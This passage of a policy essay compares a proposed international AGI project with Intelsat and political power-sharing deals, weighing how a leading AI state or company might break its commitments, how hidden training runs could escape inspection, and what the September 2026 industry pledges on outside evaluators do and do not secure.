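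Extra votes are the hardest of these benefits to take back if they include a veto over amendments. Chips are among the easiest, because a supplier can stop shipping them, although those already delivered keep working. A leader would therefore prefer votes, while its partners would prefer to offer chips.

A company is in a weaker position than a leading state because its government can change the law after the company has accepted limits and shared its technology. Departing rulers face the same commitment problem, but the company has no army to deter the government. It could ask for payment in advance, or for equity that the government would have to expropriate to take back. Its engineers may also protect it for a time, since Forethought thinks many of the best researchers would be reluctant to join a government project.

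### A leader that grows stronger

Departing rulers usually weaken after a deal, but a leading AI developer or state might grow stronger. Its AI systems could help design better ones, and Forethought considers the possibility of an "intelligence explosion", in which such progress becomes extremely fast. The leader would then have more reason than its partners to break the deal.

Suppose, for illustration, that the benefits of AI are worth 100 and an agreement gives the leader 52. If the leader tries to take everything, it loses 20 in trade and supplies whether or not it succeeds. With a 60 per cent chance of success, breaking away is worth 60 minus 20, or 40, so the leader keeps the agreement. If its chance rises to 90 per cent, breaking away is worth 70, and its partners would have to offer it 70, make success less likely or increase its losses from trying. Setting a date for reducing the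 leader's privileges could be dangerous, because a cut in its share to 40 would be just acceptable at the original odds but 30 too low at the new ones.

Intelsat's case was easier because the American lead was expected to shrink. Forethought acknowledges this difference and says the United States may be less willing to give up future influence in exchange for present control if its dominance in AI grows.

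Other countries have more leverage over AI than they had over satellites. American developers depend on chips made in Taiwan and on Dutch chipmaking machines. But Forethought notes that the United States could build its own industry, or might already own enough chips by the time it mattered. This leverage may therefore fade much as a retired general's does, except that the side losing strength would be the one trying to hold the leader to its promises. It would make sense for those countries to negotiate early and insist on safeguards that do not depend on future chip sales.

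### Breaches that are hard to see

Albertus and Menaldo argue that a written text helps people resist a breach together, which depends on people being able to see the breach. Anyone could count South Africa's cabinet ministers or notice that police had arrested a former president.

Secret AI research would be much harder to notice. Inspectors could look for the many chips and large amounts of electricity that large training runs need, but a better method may achieve the same result with less computing. Forethought's draft would require approval for training that uses more than 10^27 calculations, and lets the project change that threshold as methods improve. It would also require inspectors to check that nobody outside the project is training AI to automate AI research. A computing threshold is a poor measure of what a model can do, but testing its abilities requires judgement, which gives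 a leader room to argue.

A leader could also cheat in small steps, such as hiring researchers for a military programme one year and reclassifying a data centre the next. Each step might be too minor to justify retaliation that would harm everyone. Saleh's relatives lost their commands and he turned on his successors in public view, but governments might learn of an AI leader's breach only after the leader had become too strong to punish.

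### Privileges without a date

Without an end date, the leader would have no set moment to break away, but it could become entrenched. Forethought wants the project to avoid locking in major decisions where possible, and acknowledges that any form of international control over AGI might last extremely long. But under its draft, the leader's privileges could end only with the leader's consent, just as ending the privileges of Bosnia's parties has required those parties' consent since 1995.

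American influence in Intelsat declined partly because other countries made more use of the system, and Intelsat lost ground to regional satellites and undersea cables. The AGI project would face neither pressure, because its American share is fixed and its members would agree not to train rival models. Forethought sees a temporary monopoly as an advantage because it would give the developers time to slow down and make the technology safe, but it would also remove the competition that eventually made Intelsat's founders less important. An American majority with no end date could therefore matter far more in an AGI project than it did in Intelsat.

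### The case for staged terms

Forethought argues that a leader in AI may reject any deal without such guarantees. The United States could build AGI without its allies, so it would probably not sign a treaty that started with equal votes. Intelsat took only two years to set up because it began with a few countries and left the most difficult questions for later. If AGI arrives within a few years, a slower negotiation over fairer terms might finish too late to matter.

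The allies also had a reason to accept unequal terms in 1964. They had considered building a rival system, but realised that their technology was too far behind. With 39 per cent of the votes they had some access to the technology and a say in important decisions, and nine years later they had much more. Slovo similarly argued that the ANC should take office and continue the struggle from there.

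This argument is convincing for an interim deal whose terms actually expire, but weaker for one that relies on the leader to agree to a replacement. Negotiators could reduce the risk by making the leader's extra votes expire unless a majority of the other members renewed them. They could also reduce the votes gradually, so that the leader never had much to lose on a single date. These changes would help against a leader that preferred to stay within the rules but refused to amend them, though not against one that had become strong enough to ignore the treaty.

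### The pledges of September 2026

In September 2026, AI companies made promises without a treaty or any guarantee in return. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on 12 September, Anthropic's head, Dario Amodei, called for outside evaluators to work inside AI companies, for the industry to coordinate how fast it advances, and for governments to cooperate. Anthropic committed to accepting the evaluators without waiting for its rivals. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, promised that his company would do the same.

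On 29 September Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed an accord at the White House with President Donald Trump. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee, and that Trump said he would name someone to oversee it. Signing was voluntary and the accord is not legally enforceable, though Trump described it as "morally binding".

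These commitments concern supervision and do not require any company to stop developing more powerful models. Amodei's proposal to coordinate the pace of development would go further, but a company that slowed down would still need assurance that its competitors had slowed down too. For now, companies keep their promises mainly because breaking them could damage their reputations or bring stricter laws.

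The evaluators may still be useful for a later agreement, because people inside a company can notice research that an outside inspector would miss. But they would depend on the company for access, and the September pledges have no treaty or law behind them to stop it from withdrawing that access. If a company did so publicly, its rivals would at least have a warning, which a secret training run would not give them.
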